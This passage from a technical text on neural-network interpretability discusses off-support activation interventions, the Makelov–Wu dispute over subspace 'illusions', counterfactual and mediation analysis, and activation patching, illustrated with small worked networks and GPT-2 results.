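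### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence cannot affect the output. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. If v is in the null space of W, meaning Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation ψ. They define its behavioural null space as the changes v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x under study. They also describe a feature that affects later layers only through its sign. Replacing one positive value of this feature with another may create a combination that never occurs, but it doesn't change the output.

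Whether divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher claims. A change in the null space of ψ does not affect ψ's final output, but it may alter steps within ψ, so it could mislead someone studying those steps.

Divergence does harm when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. In their example, an activation vector (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units:

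- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural vectors. The intervention takes the mean of class A minus the mean of class B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each class B vector.

| Activation vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
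|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited vectors get a positive score, as intended. The edited version of (0, 0, 1, 0) gets it from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural vector. The edited version of (0, 0, 1, 1) gets it from unit 1, which is also active on a natural class A vector. Grant and colleagues conclude that the edit changes the decision only through an unnatural circuit, but their numbers support this only for (0, 0, 1, 0).

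As a check, they move each edited vector to the nearest blend of the natural class A vectors, and the effect disappears. But the nearest blend in both cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which no input produces either. It lies halfway between two class A vectors, yet the network gives it a score of 0. The move removes the effects through both unit 1 and unit 3, so the check can't show that the hidden pathway was responsible.

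An unnatural state may also look harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that pushes the network towards it. After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), the network predicts A as intended when the context value is below 0.75, but C when it is higher. Without the edit, the network predicts C only when the value exceeds 1.25. Nobody can test every context, so the researchers recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating interventions in varied contexts.

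### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how swapping a subspace can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. They add two perpendicular directions of activation space. One, called disconnected, varies with the feature of interest but has no effect on later layers. The other, called dormant, could change the output but barely varies across natural inputs. A swap along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to move the activation along the dormant one.

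A linear network with three hidden units shows the arithmetic. From an input x it computes h = (x, 0, x), then y = 2h₂ + h₃, so the output equals the input. The unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Take a run with x = 1 and swap in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5:

1. The difference between the two hidden states is (4, 0, 4).
2. Its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0).
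3. The altered hidden state is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the swap did not replace h₃. No input produces the altered state, because h₂ is 0 in every natural run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task, where the model uses whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to find a single direction along which swapping activations between sentences with opposite name orders would make the model answer with the repeated name. They looked at the last token, both in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

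The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 per cent, the model on average has no preference, and above that it favours the wrong name.

| What was swapped | MLP in layer 8 (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only its connected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only its disconnected part | 0 | 13.9 |

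In the MLP, most of the effect depended on combining the two parts. The disconnected part lies in the null space of the MLP's output matrix, which maps 3,072 numbers to the 768 of the residual stream. The null space therefore contains at least three-quarters of the activation space's dimensions. In the residual stream, the connected part alone did nearly as well as the full direction. For that test, Makelov and colleagues defined the connected part as what three attention heads known to select the name could read.

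They found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where swapping activations along one direction could change the city the model gave for the Eiffel Tower. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect. A similar construction closely approximated ROME, a method that edits facts by changing a weight matrix. This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

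Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this unlikely, because DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They also expect such directions in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the computation.

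### The reply, and where the dispute stands

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a good explanation may include a disconnected part.

Their main example uses the linear network with three hidden units. The direction (0, 0, 1) picks out h₃, the unit that carries the signal, and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

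That figure comes from using a vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap of the whole subspace along the connected part, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1. The altered state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but here it removes the discrepancy. Even with rescaling, the test cannot separate the two directions. The output of this network depends on a single combination of hidden units, so the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, points the same way as the rescaled vector, and that direction passes too.

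The toy network also shows that whether a swap forces an unusual state depends on the choice of variables. Swapping h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, just as none produces (3, 2, 1), because h₁ and h₃ are always equal on natural runs. But the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, which is 5 in both cases and would be 5 on a natural run with x = 5. If that sum is the variable, both swaps give it an ordinary value. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden space would exchange the roles of the two directions, but reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP's activations and the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs.

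Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this measure is too strict for one component, because several components share the signal about name order. A swap that removes almost half of the model's preference therefore matters, even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

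Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to measure the disputed effects by comparing a learned swap with an unlearned swap of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

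In the linear network, the effects of the separate directions add up exactly to the effect of swapping the whole activation. For a swap from x = 5 into x = 1, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by +4, (1, −1, 0)/√2 by −4, and (0, 0, 1) by +4, for a total change of 4. If effects also add up in GPT-2's MLP, the rest of the activation must offset the learned direction's effect by about 55 percentage points. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success has a larger effect than the whole-activation swap, by 17 points.

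Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the target answer. In the final state before the output of Llama 3.2 3B, on a task about the languages of cities, swapping along a direction trained this way had a larger effect than swapping the whole state on all 100 test pairs. Training directions to match the whole-state effect instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Inside the networks, cross-entropy training also found directions that changed the output where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. These changes were mostly small and acted largely through attention weights. Checking the size of the edit would not catch them, because the edit is never larger than the difference between two natural activations.

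Tanyel and Ayvaz regard the label "illusion" as a question of interpretation that their comparison can't settle. The whole-state swap is a useful reference, but it can still produce an unnatural state. In the copy network, for example, swapping all of unit A gives A = 0 with B = 1. A whole-state effect of zero can also mean either that the network doesn't use the component or that two real contributions cancel.

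### Can an impossible state explain normal behaviour?

The case against off-support interventions can be set out as an argument:

1. An explanation of a network's behaviour concerns how it processes inputs from a stated distribution.
2. On those inputs, the later layers receive only states in the support.
3. The later layers' responses to those states do not determine their responses to other states.
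4. Therefore, a response to a state outside the support is not evidence about how the network processes those inputs.

The copy network's four output rules agree on every natural state but not on A = 0 and B = 1, so natural responses can leave other responses undetermined. But the conclusion does not follow from this alone. Forcing A = 0 and B = 1, a state no input produces, tests the claim that either unit is enough to make the output 1. Interventions that stay within the support cannot distinguish the four rules.

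A defender of the argument can answer that we don't need to distinguish the rules, because they give the same output on every input that matters. The opposing view is that a mechanism is a function, defined by its response to any setting of its inputs, so two functions that differ anywhere are different mechanisms. This view is already built into the definition of an arrow in a causal graph, which allows any setting of the other variables, including impossible ones. Wu and colleagues come close to this view when they say that well-supported cases of the "illusion" would be evidence of latent causal structure.

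A drawback of this view is that it counts a unit as part of the mechanism even if no input activates it. In the three-unit network, h₂ is 0 in every natural run but still counts, because it connects to the output with weight 2. The output responds to h₂, but h₂ carries no information about the input. Makelov and colleagues object to claims that such a unit carries information, which are claims about what the network uses. Off-support interventions are better evidence about what the network could use.

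*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that should answer a chosen distribution of causal questions about the network. Whether that distribution should include questions about states that no input produces depends on the purpose of the explanation, so the researcher has to state that purpose.

Requiring a fixed input distribution can also be too narrow. Suppose a researcher studied the AND network only on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). Forcing A to 1 on (0,0) would create the state A = 1 and B = 0, which is outside the support, and the output would be 0. This result would correctly predict the network's output on the input (1,0), if it were used later. The corresponding experiment in the copy network doesn't predict its behaviour on any future input, because no input gives its two units different values.

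### Keeping interventions within the support

Replacing the whole state with a natural state from another run only reproduces that run's output, so we learn nothing about the separate parts. Drawing A from its distribution given B also stays within the support, but in the copy network the draw always equals the value A already had.

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to change how DAS learns its subspace. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the values the swap is supposed to produce. They call this average the counterfactual latent vector, h_CL, and penalise the altered activation ĥ for being far from it:

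L = L_DAS + ε[½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)].

L_DAS is the usual loss for matching the predicted output, ε sets the strength of the penalty, and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

A second version drops L_DAS and applies the penalty only within the subspaces that represent the causal variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on a small classifier whose artificial activations had two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent with both. Subspaces trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence correlated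 with lower accuracy on the left-out classes (R² = 0.73). But those runs used three different losses, so the correlation could partly reflect other differences between them.

The penalty reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues note that it can't rule out hidden pathways. Its target is an average of natural activations, which may itself be a state that no input produces. In their example with three ReLU units, the average of the two class A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not assign to class A.

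They also propose a test for whether an altered activation's divergence from natural activations is harmless. The test finds the nearest natural activations, fits a flat surface through them, and isolates the part of the altered activation that lies off the surface. It then adds this part to many natural activations and classifies the divergence as harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance. The result covers only the activations tested, so the test can miss a change that appears in other contexts.

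Bleher keeps states natural by moving the input until the chosen neurons fall silent, but has tried this only on very small networks.

Another approach is to repair edited activations with a diffusion model, as Luo and colleagues and related work on protein models did in 2026. These models cover one layer and one token at a time, so a repaired vector may not fit the activations at other positions. A model of the full joint distribution would face a different problem in the copy network. If a researcher forces A to 0 while B is 1, the repair can only produce one of the two natural states, (0,0) or (1,1). Moving to (1,1) undoes the intervention, and moving to (0,0) also changes B, so neither repair shows the effect of changing A alone.

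## Counterfactual queries about a single run

A counterfactual query combines a record of what happened in one run with the result of changing that same run. For example, an investigator might ask whether a language model that answered a prompt wrongly would have answered it correctly if a certain activation had been different. An interventional distribution does not explain any particular run, because it averages over runs.

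### Several runs on the same input

Let Y_a(u) be the output on input u when somebody forces A to the value a. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* calls this the potential response. A single input u determines the potential responses to every possible intervention at once. The counterfactual distribution is the joint distribution of these responses when u comes from the input distribution. For two settings of A,

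P(Y_a = y, Y_a′ = y′) = the total probability of all inputs u for which Y_a(u) = y and Y_a′(u) = y′.

The list can also include the activations and output of the unaltered run. If the network uses random numbers as it computes, all the runs share those too.

For the AND network, let Y₀ be the output when we force A to 0, and Y₁ the output when we force A to 1. The whole counterfactual distribution then fits in one table.

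| Input (X1, X2) | Probability | A | Y | Y₀ | Y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Y₀ and Y₁ columns each give an interventional distribution. Y₀ is always 0, and Y₁ is 1 in half of the runs. The counterfactual distribution also shows which entries share a row. To estimate it for a large network, a researcher has to run every version of the network on the same sampled inputs and store the results together, because new inputs for each version would give only the separate distribution of each column.

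### Infer, force, recompute

Suppose the record of a run contains only A = 0 and Y = 0. How likely is it that Y would have been 1 if A had been 1? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the outside causes from the record. Two inputs are consistent with A = 0 and Y = 0, namely (0,0) with probability 0.4 and (0,1) with probability 0.1. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.
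2. Force the activation. As before, setting A to 1 makes Y equal to B.
3. Recompute the output, using the probabilities from step 1. The altered network gives 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (0,1).

The answer is therefore

P(Y₁ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

In the recordings, P(Y=1 | A=1) was 0.8, and forcing A to 1 in every run gave P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5. The counterfactual probability is 0.2. Each number is the share of runs in which B is 1, taken over a different set of runs. The 0.8 is for runs in which A happened to be 1, the 0.5 is for all runs, and the 0.2 is for runs in which A was 0, where B is usually 0. Skipping step 1 and using the original input distribution gives 0.5, which is the answer to the interventional question.

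The three figures also fit together arithmetically. Forcing A to 1 changes nothing in a run where A was already 1, so in those runs Y₁ equals the recorded output. Each group makes up half of all runs, and

P(Y₁ = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

If all four inputs are equally likely, all three figures become 0.5.

### When only part of the run is known

An investigator who still has the complete input can skip the inference, because only one input has positive probability. If it was (0,1), the output would have been 1, and if it was (0,0), the output would have been 0. Neither answer involves any uncertainty. Probabilities enter only when the record leaves several inputs possible, and step 1 then produces a posterior distribution over inputs, calculated by Bayes' rule:

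P(u | record) = P(record | u) P(u) / P(record).

In a deterministic network, P(record | u) is 1 if input u produces the record and 0 if it does not. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the inputs that produce the record, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The answer to a counterfactual query can depend heavily on what the record contains.

| Known about the run | Inputs that remain possible | P(Y₁ = 1), given the record |
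|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | 0.5 |
| Y = 0 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | 1/6 |
| A = 0 | (0,0), (0,1) | 0.2 |
| A = 1 | (1,1), (1,0) | 0.8 |
| A = 0 and B = 1 | (0,1) | 1 |

Each answer describes a different group of runs, so the answers don't contradict one another. For example, runs with Y = 0 have total probability 0.6, and only (0,1), with probability 0.1, would have given Y = 1, so the answer is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The row for A = 0 has the same answer as a record of both A = 0 and Y = 0, because Y is always 0 when A is 0.

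The answer depends on the input distribution even though the question concerns a single run. If the inputs were equally likely, the answer for A = 0 would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. An investigator who has a language model's logged output but not the prompt would face the same problem on a larger scale, because many very different prompts could have produced that output and the posterior would depend on how common each prompt is.

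For a small network, a researcher can compute the posterior by listing all the inputs. For a larger one, the simplest method is to sample inputs, keep those whose runs match the record, and rerun them with the activation forced. Of 1,000 runs of the AND network, about 500 would match A = 0. If the record were a long vector of continuous activations, almost no sampled run would match it exactly, so the researcher would have to accept approximate matches or search for inputs that fit. This problem doesn't arise in most interpretability experiments, because the researchers chose the prompts and still have them.

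### Two networks that interventions on A cannot tell apart

How often Y is 1 under each setting of A does not determine what Y would have been in a particular run if A had been different. For example, let A and B be independent fair bits, and compare two output rules: Y = B, which ignores A, and Y = A xor B, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. A ReLU network can compute the second rule as ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A).

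Suppose a researcher records or forces A and observes Y, but never observes B. Under both rules, each of the four combinations of A and Y occurs in a quarter of the recorded runs, and Y = 1 half of the time whether A is forced to 0 or to 1. The two networks therefore have the same observational and interventional distributions over A and Y. But flipping A changes the output in every run of the xor network and in no run of the network that copies B. So for a run with A = 0 and Y = 0, the probability that Y would have been 1 had A been 1 is 1 in the xor network and 0 in the other.

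We can see where the information goes missing by sorting runs according to how the output responds to A. There are only four possibilities.

| Response to A | Y₀ | Y₁ | Share if Y = A xor B | Share if Y = B | Share in the AND network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follows A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposes A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

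When A is forced to 1, the fraction of runs that give 1 is the combined share of runs that always give 1 and runs that follow A. When A is forced to 0, that fraction is the combined share of runs that always give 1 and runs that oppose A. These two sums don't determine the separate shares of the four types of run, the fourth being runs that always give 0. In the xor network, the shares of runs that follow A and oppose A are equal, so the average effect of A is zero.

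A component can therefore change every output and still have a published average effect of zero. The average omits how each output changes, but anyone with the network and its inputs can find this out by running the same input under both settings of A, or by recording B as well. Averages of the absolute or squared change on each input, such as the mean squared changes given earlier for different ablations, would distinguish the two networks because they depend on paired runs.

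### Necessary and sufficient activations

Researchers often describe a component as necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), which Jin Tian and Pearl first published in 2000, gives both words a precise counterfactual meaning. Applied to the event A = 1 and the outcome Y = 1, the definitions are:

- The probability of necessity, P(Y₀ = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1). Among runs in which A and Y were both 1, this is the share in which Y would have been 0 had A been 0.
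- The probability of sufficiency, P(Y₁ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0). Among runs in which both were 0, this is the share in which Y would have been 1 had A been 1.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, P(Y₀ = 0, Y₁ = 1). Among all runs, this is the share in which Y would follow A whichever way somebody set it.

Epidemiologists use the probability of necessity to estimate how likely it is that an exposure caused a patient's disease, and courts use it in disputes over legal responsibility. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that exposure would have made a healthy, unexposed person ill.

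| Output rule | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND network | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Y = A xor B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y = B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND network, A = 1 is necessary for every positive output, but in the runs where A = 0, changing it to 1 would rarely have made the output positive. If the inputs were equally likely, the probability of sufficiency would rise to 0.5, while the probability of necessity would stay at 1.

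The value in the last column is a weighted sum of the other two. In a run where Y follows A, the recorded values of A and Y must be equal, so each such run belongs to one of the two groups used in the definitions. This gives

P(both) = P(A=1, Y=1) × necessity + P(A=0, Y=0) × sufficiency,

which for the AND network is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Ablating a component only on prompts that the model answers correctly measures something close to necessity. Inserting the component's value from a successful run into runs that fail measures something close to sufficiency. If a paper calls a component "important" based on one of these experiments, readers can't infer the result of the other.

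Researchers who have only recordings and interventional averages can still bound these probabilities. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes the standard method as a linear program, which finds the lowest and highest values among all the counterfactual distributions that fit the data. In the AND network, Y is never 1 when A is forced to 0, so there are no runs where Y is 1 regardless of A, and none where Y is the opposite of A. The share of runs where Y follows A must then be 0.5, so the two bounds are equal. For the other two rules, the data allow any share from 0 to 0.5. The true share is 0 in the network that copies B and 0.5 in the xor network, so no method could narrow the range without more information. Knowing part of the causal graph can provide it. Someone with the network's weights doesn't need bounds, because rerunning the same inputs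 with A changed gives the exact values.

### Activation patching as a nested counterfactual

A nested counterfactual sets a variable to the value it would take in another hypothetical situation, rather than to a constant as in the queries so far. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the general form as Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome under treatment a when an intermediate variable M has the value it would take under treatment a′. For a neural network, the treatments are inputs, so Y(x, A(x′)) is the output on input x with activation A set to its value on input x′.

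Activation patching computes Y(x, A(x′)) directly. It runs the network on x′ to get the activation A(x′), then runs it on x with that value patched in.

Let x be (0,1) and x′ be (1,0). The AND network outputs 0 on both. But A is 1 on x′ and B is 1 on x, so patching A from x′ into the run on x gives an output of 1. A patched run combines parts of the computation from both original runs, so its output can differ from both of theirs.

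Researchers disagree about whether patching should be called "counterfactual", but it gives the same number as the definition of a counterfactual. For a fixed pair of inputs, the result is deterministic. Results have a distribution only when the researcher samples pairs, and that distribution depends on the sampling method, so a patching result is incomplete without a description of the pairs. If x and x′ are independent draws from the input distribution, the mean patched output of the AND network is 0.25, as it was for resample ablation. If x′ always differs from x only in the bit X1, the mean is 0.1, because only the run on (0,1) gives 1.

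### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis uses nested counterfactuals to measure how much of the effect of changing the input from x to x′ passes through one component. The standard definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first published in 2001. With A as the component of interest, they are:

- Total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x).
- Natural direct effect = Y(x′, A(x)) − Y(x). The input changes, but A keeps its old value.
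- Natural indirect effect = Y(x, A(x′)) − Y(x). The input stays the same, but A takes its new value.

The natural indirect effect is the change in output that activation patching produces. One can measure a direct effect by holding the intermediate variables constant, but there is no variable to hold constant that would block the direct path and leave the indirect ones open. Pearl's definition solved this old problem by sending different versions of the treatment along different paths.

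It is tempting to expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. In the AND network they don't.

| Change of input | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect through A |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (0,0) to (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From (1,1) to (0,0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the input changes from (0,0) to (1,1), the output changes only if both hidden units change. Changing A alone has no effect, and neither does changing everything except A. When the input changes from (1,1) to (0,0), either change is enough to turn the output off, so each has an effect equal to the total. A researcher who patches A from (1,1) into the run on (0,0) would therefore conclude that A does nothing, but would conclude that it accounts for the whole effect after patching in the opposite direction.

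Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For the change from (0,0) to (1,1), this gives 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear network, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its direct effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

Pearl's own example has the same structure as the AND network. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient takes the drug but no aspirin, as when untreated, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. An experimenter who gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug would find that the drug works. Pearl calls this effect a controlled direct effect, because the experimenter chooses the value of the intermediate variable, such as one aspirin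 for everyone. It is an ordinary interventional quantity, whereas the natural direct effect requires knowing how much aspirin this particular patient would have taken without the drug.

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to gender bias in language models. They measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. For "The nurse said that", the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raises it to about 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this sentence is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

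One study of attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The researchers ran the model again with "he" in place of "she", then gave chosen heads in the original run the attention weights from the second run. In GPT-2 small, a well-chosen set of 10 heads had as large an indirect effect as all 144 heads together. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. The researchers did not find the same concentration in a copy of the model with random weights.

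The other 134 heads may still be active despite this result. Vig and colleagues report that many heads reduce the effect, so a set chosen for its large positive effect can match the full set while the remaining heads partly cancel one another. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent from the effect of changing them all at once, which suggests that the heads interact little on this task. Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. The AND network shows that effects don't always add up this way in other networks.

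### A patient cannot be rerun, but a network can

In medicine, natural effects are hard to estimate because they combine what would happen to the same person under two different treatments. Researchers can run a trial to compare average outcomes with and without a drug, and can also assign everyone a fixed dose of aspirin. But they can't observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, because they would have to treat that patient to find out. Pearl concludes that researchers can't generally calculate average natural effects from trials, even trials that randomise both the drug and the aspirin. They need a further assumption, for example that among patients with the same measured characteristics, the aspirin a patient would take is unrelated to how the patient would respond to each combination of drug and aspirin.

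Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. As Vig and colleagues noted, this problem doesn't apply to neural networks. A researcher can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention, and the first run doesn't affect the second. If the model chooses its words at random, both runs must also use the same random numbers. The researcher can then count how many cases fall into each of the four response types, whereas a medical researcher can only put bounds on those numbers.

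Networks also allow experiments that would be physically impossible in a patient. Consider a small linear model in which an input X feeds two units, L = X and M = X + L, and the output is Y = L + M. When X goes from 0 to 1, Y goes from 0 to 3. Three paths carry the change:

| Path | What changes | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → L → Y | The output receives the new L, but M keeps its old value | 1 |
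| X → M → Y | M receives the new X and the old L | 1 |
| X → L → M → Y | M receives the old X and the new L, while the output receives the old L | 1 |

Patching M as a whole changes Y by 2 because the patch affects both paths through M. Separating their effects requires path patching, in which the researcher computes the value M would take if only one of its inputs changed, then inserts that value into the original run. Geiger and colleagues describe this as a recursive intervention because the inserted value comes from a run that itself contains an intervention.

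Isolating the effect along the path X → L → M → Y requires the unit L to send its new value to M and its old value to the output at the same time. A few lines of code can do this in a neural network, but no patient can have two values of the same bodily variable at once. Pearl notes that this kind of effect cannot in general be determined from data, even without confounding. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* makes the broader point that a well-defined counterfactual isn't necessarily available to an experimenter, but becomes available when a system allows different mechanisms to receive different versions of the same variable.

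### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

Patching can also test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm, because a researcher can make the same swap in both and compare the outputs. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It replaces a value in a run on the base input with the corresponding value from a run on the source input.

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, then adds the third, and that a hidden unit called L3 holds S1.

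1. Run the algorithm on the base input [1, 3, 5]. S1 is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source input [4, 5, 6]. S1 is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set S1 to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on both inputs, copy L3 from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output is 14.

An output of 14 supports the hypothesis and is informative because neither original run produced that number. If the output stayed at 9, L3 would have no influence here. An output of 15 would suggest that L3 holds the complete sum.

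A single swap does not always identify the error when a hypothesis fails. If L3 held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If it held the sum of the second and third numbers, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With the source input changed to [4, 5, 9], these two possibilities predict different outputs, 12 and 15, while the original hypothesis still predicts 14. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy.

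If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing and this measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs. The measure is more demanding when the inputs differ. Suppose the hypothesis is that hidden unit A of the AND network holds the final answer, X1 AND X2, and the network passes it on to the output. This algorithm gives the right output on all four inputs. If it were correct, the output after a swap should equal the source's answer, but the network actually outputs the AND of the source's A and the base's B. With independently drawn inputs, the two agree only 75 per cent of the time. The correct hypothesis, that A holds X1, scores 100 per cent.

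A related method, causal scrubbing, makes swaps that should not change the output if the hypothesis is true. It uses source inputs for which the proposed variable has the same value as on the base input. The false hypothesis about A also fails this test. X1 AND X2 is 0 for both (0,1) and (1,0), yet copying A from the run on (1,0) into the run on (0,1) changes the output from 0 to 1.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which one can check every case. The input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, square or pentagon, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input has a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, and the source input has the reverse, so the correct output for both is False. If the researcher copies the result for the second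 pair from source to base, both results in the base run are "matching", so the output should become True.

With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate result, and another 531,441 for replacing both results from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm, and confirmed in code that the two agreed in every case. When they trained a network on the task instead, they could not tell from its weights whether it used this algorithm. They found a match only when they used distributed alignment search to look for directions in activation space instead of individual units.

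The need to find the right location is a serious practical limitation, because a failed test may mean either that the algorithm is wrong or only that the researcher looked in the wrong place. The Stanford AI Lab post calls the number of possible matches between variables and parts of a large network astronomical, and suggests using probes and similar methods to choose which to test. Researchers who can train the network themselves can also fix the location in advance. In interchange intervention training, they make swaps during training and penalise the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's. In the addition example, the network would learn to output 9 and 15 on the original inputs and 14 after the swap.

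## What a counterfactual holds fixed, and whether patching does so

Researchers disagree about whether activation patching can answer counterfactual questions. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second of the three steps in Pearl's procedure (infer, force, recompute). They say the other two steps need a structural causal model, which patching does not supply. They conclude that most claims labeled "counterfactual" in interpretability are actually interventional.

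In their example, a language model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". The question is what it would have output if the activations at layer 5 had taken the values they have on "The Colosseum is in". The inference step, as they describe it, is meant to identify what in the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led from this prompt to "Paris". The recomputation step then has to hold those factors fixed.

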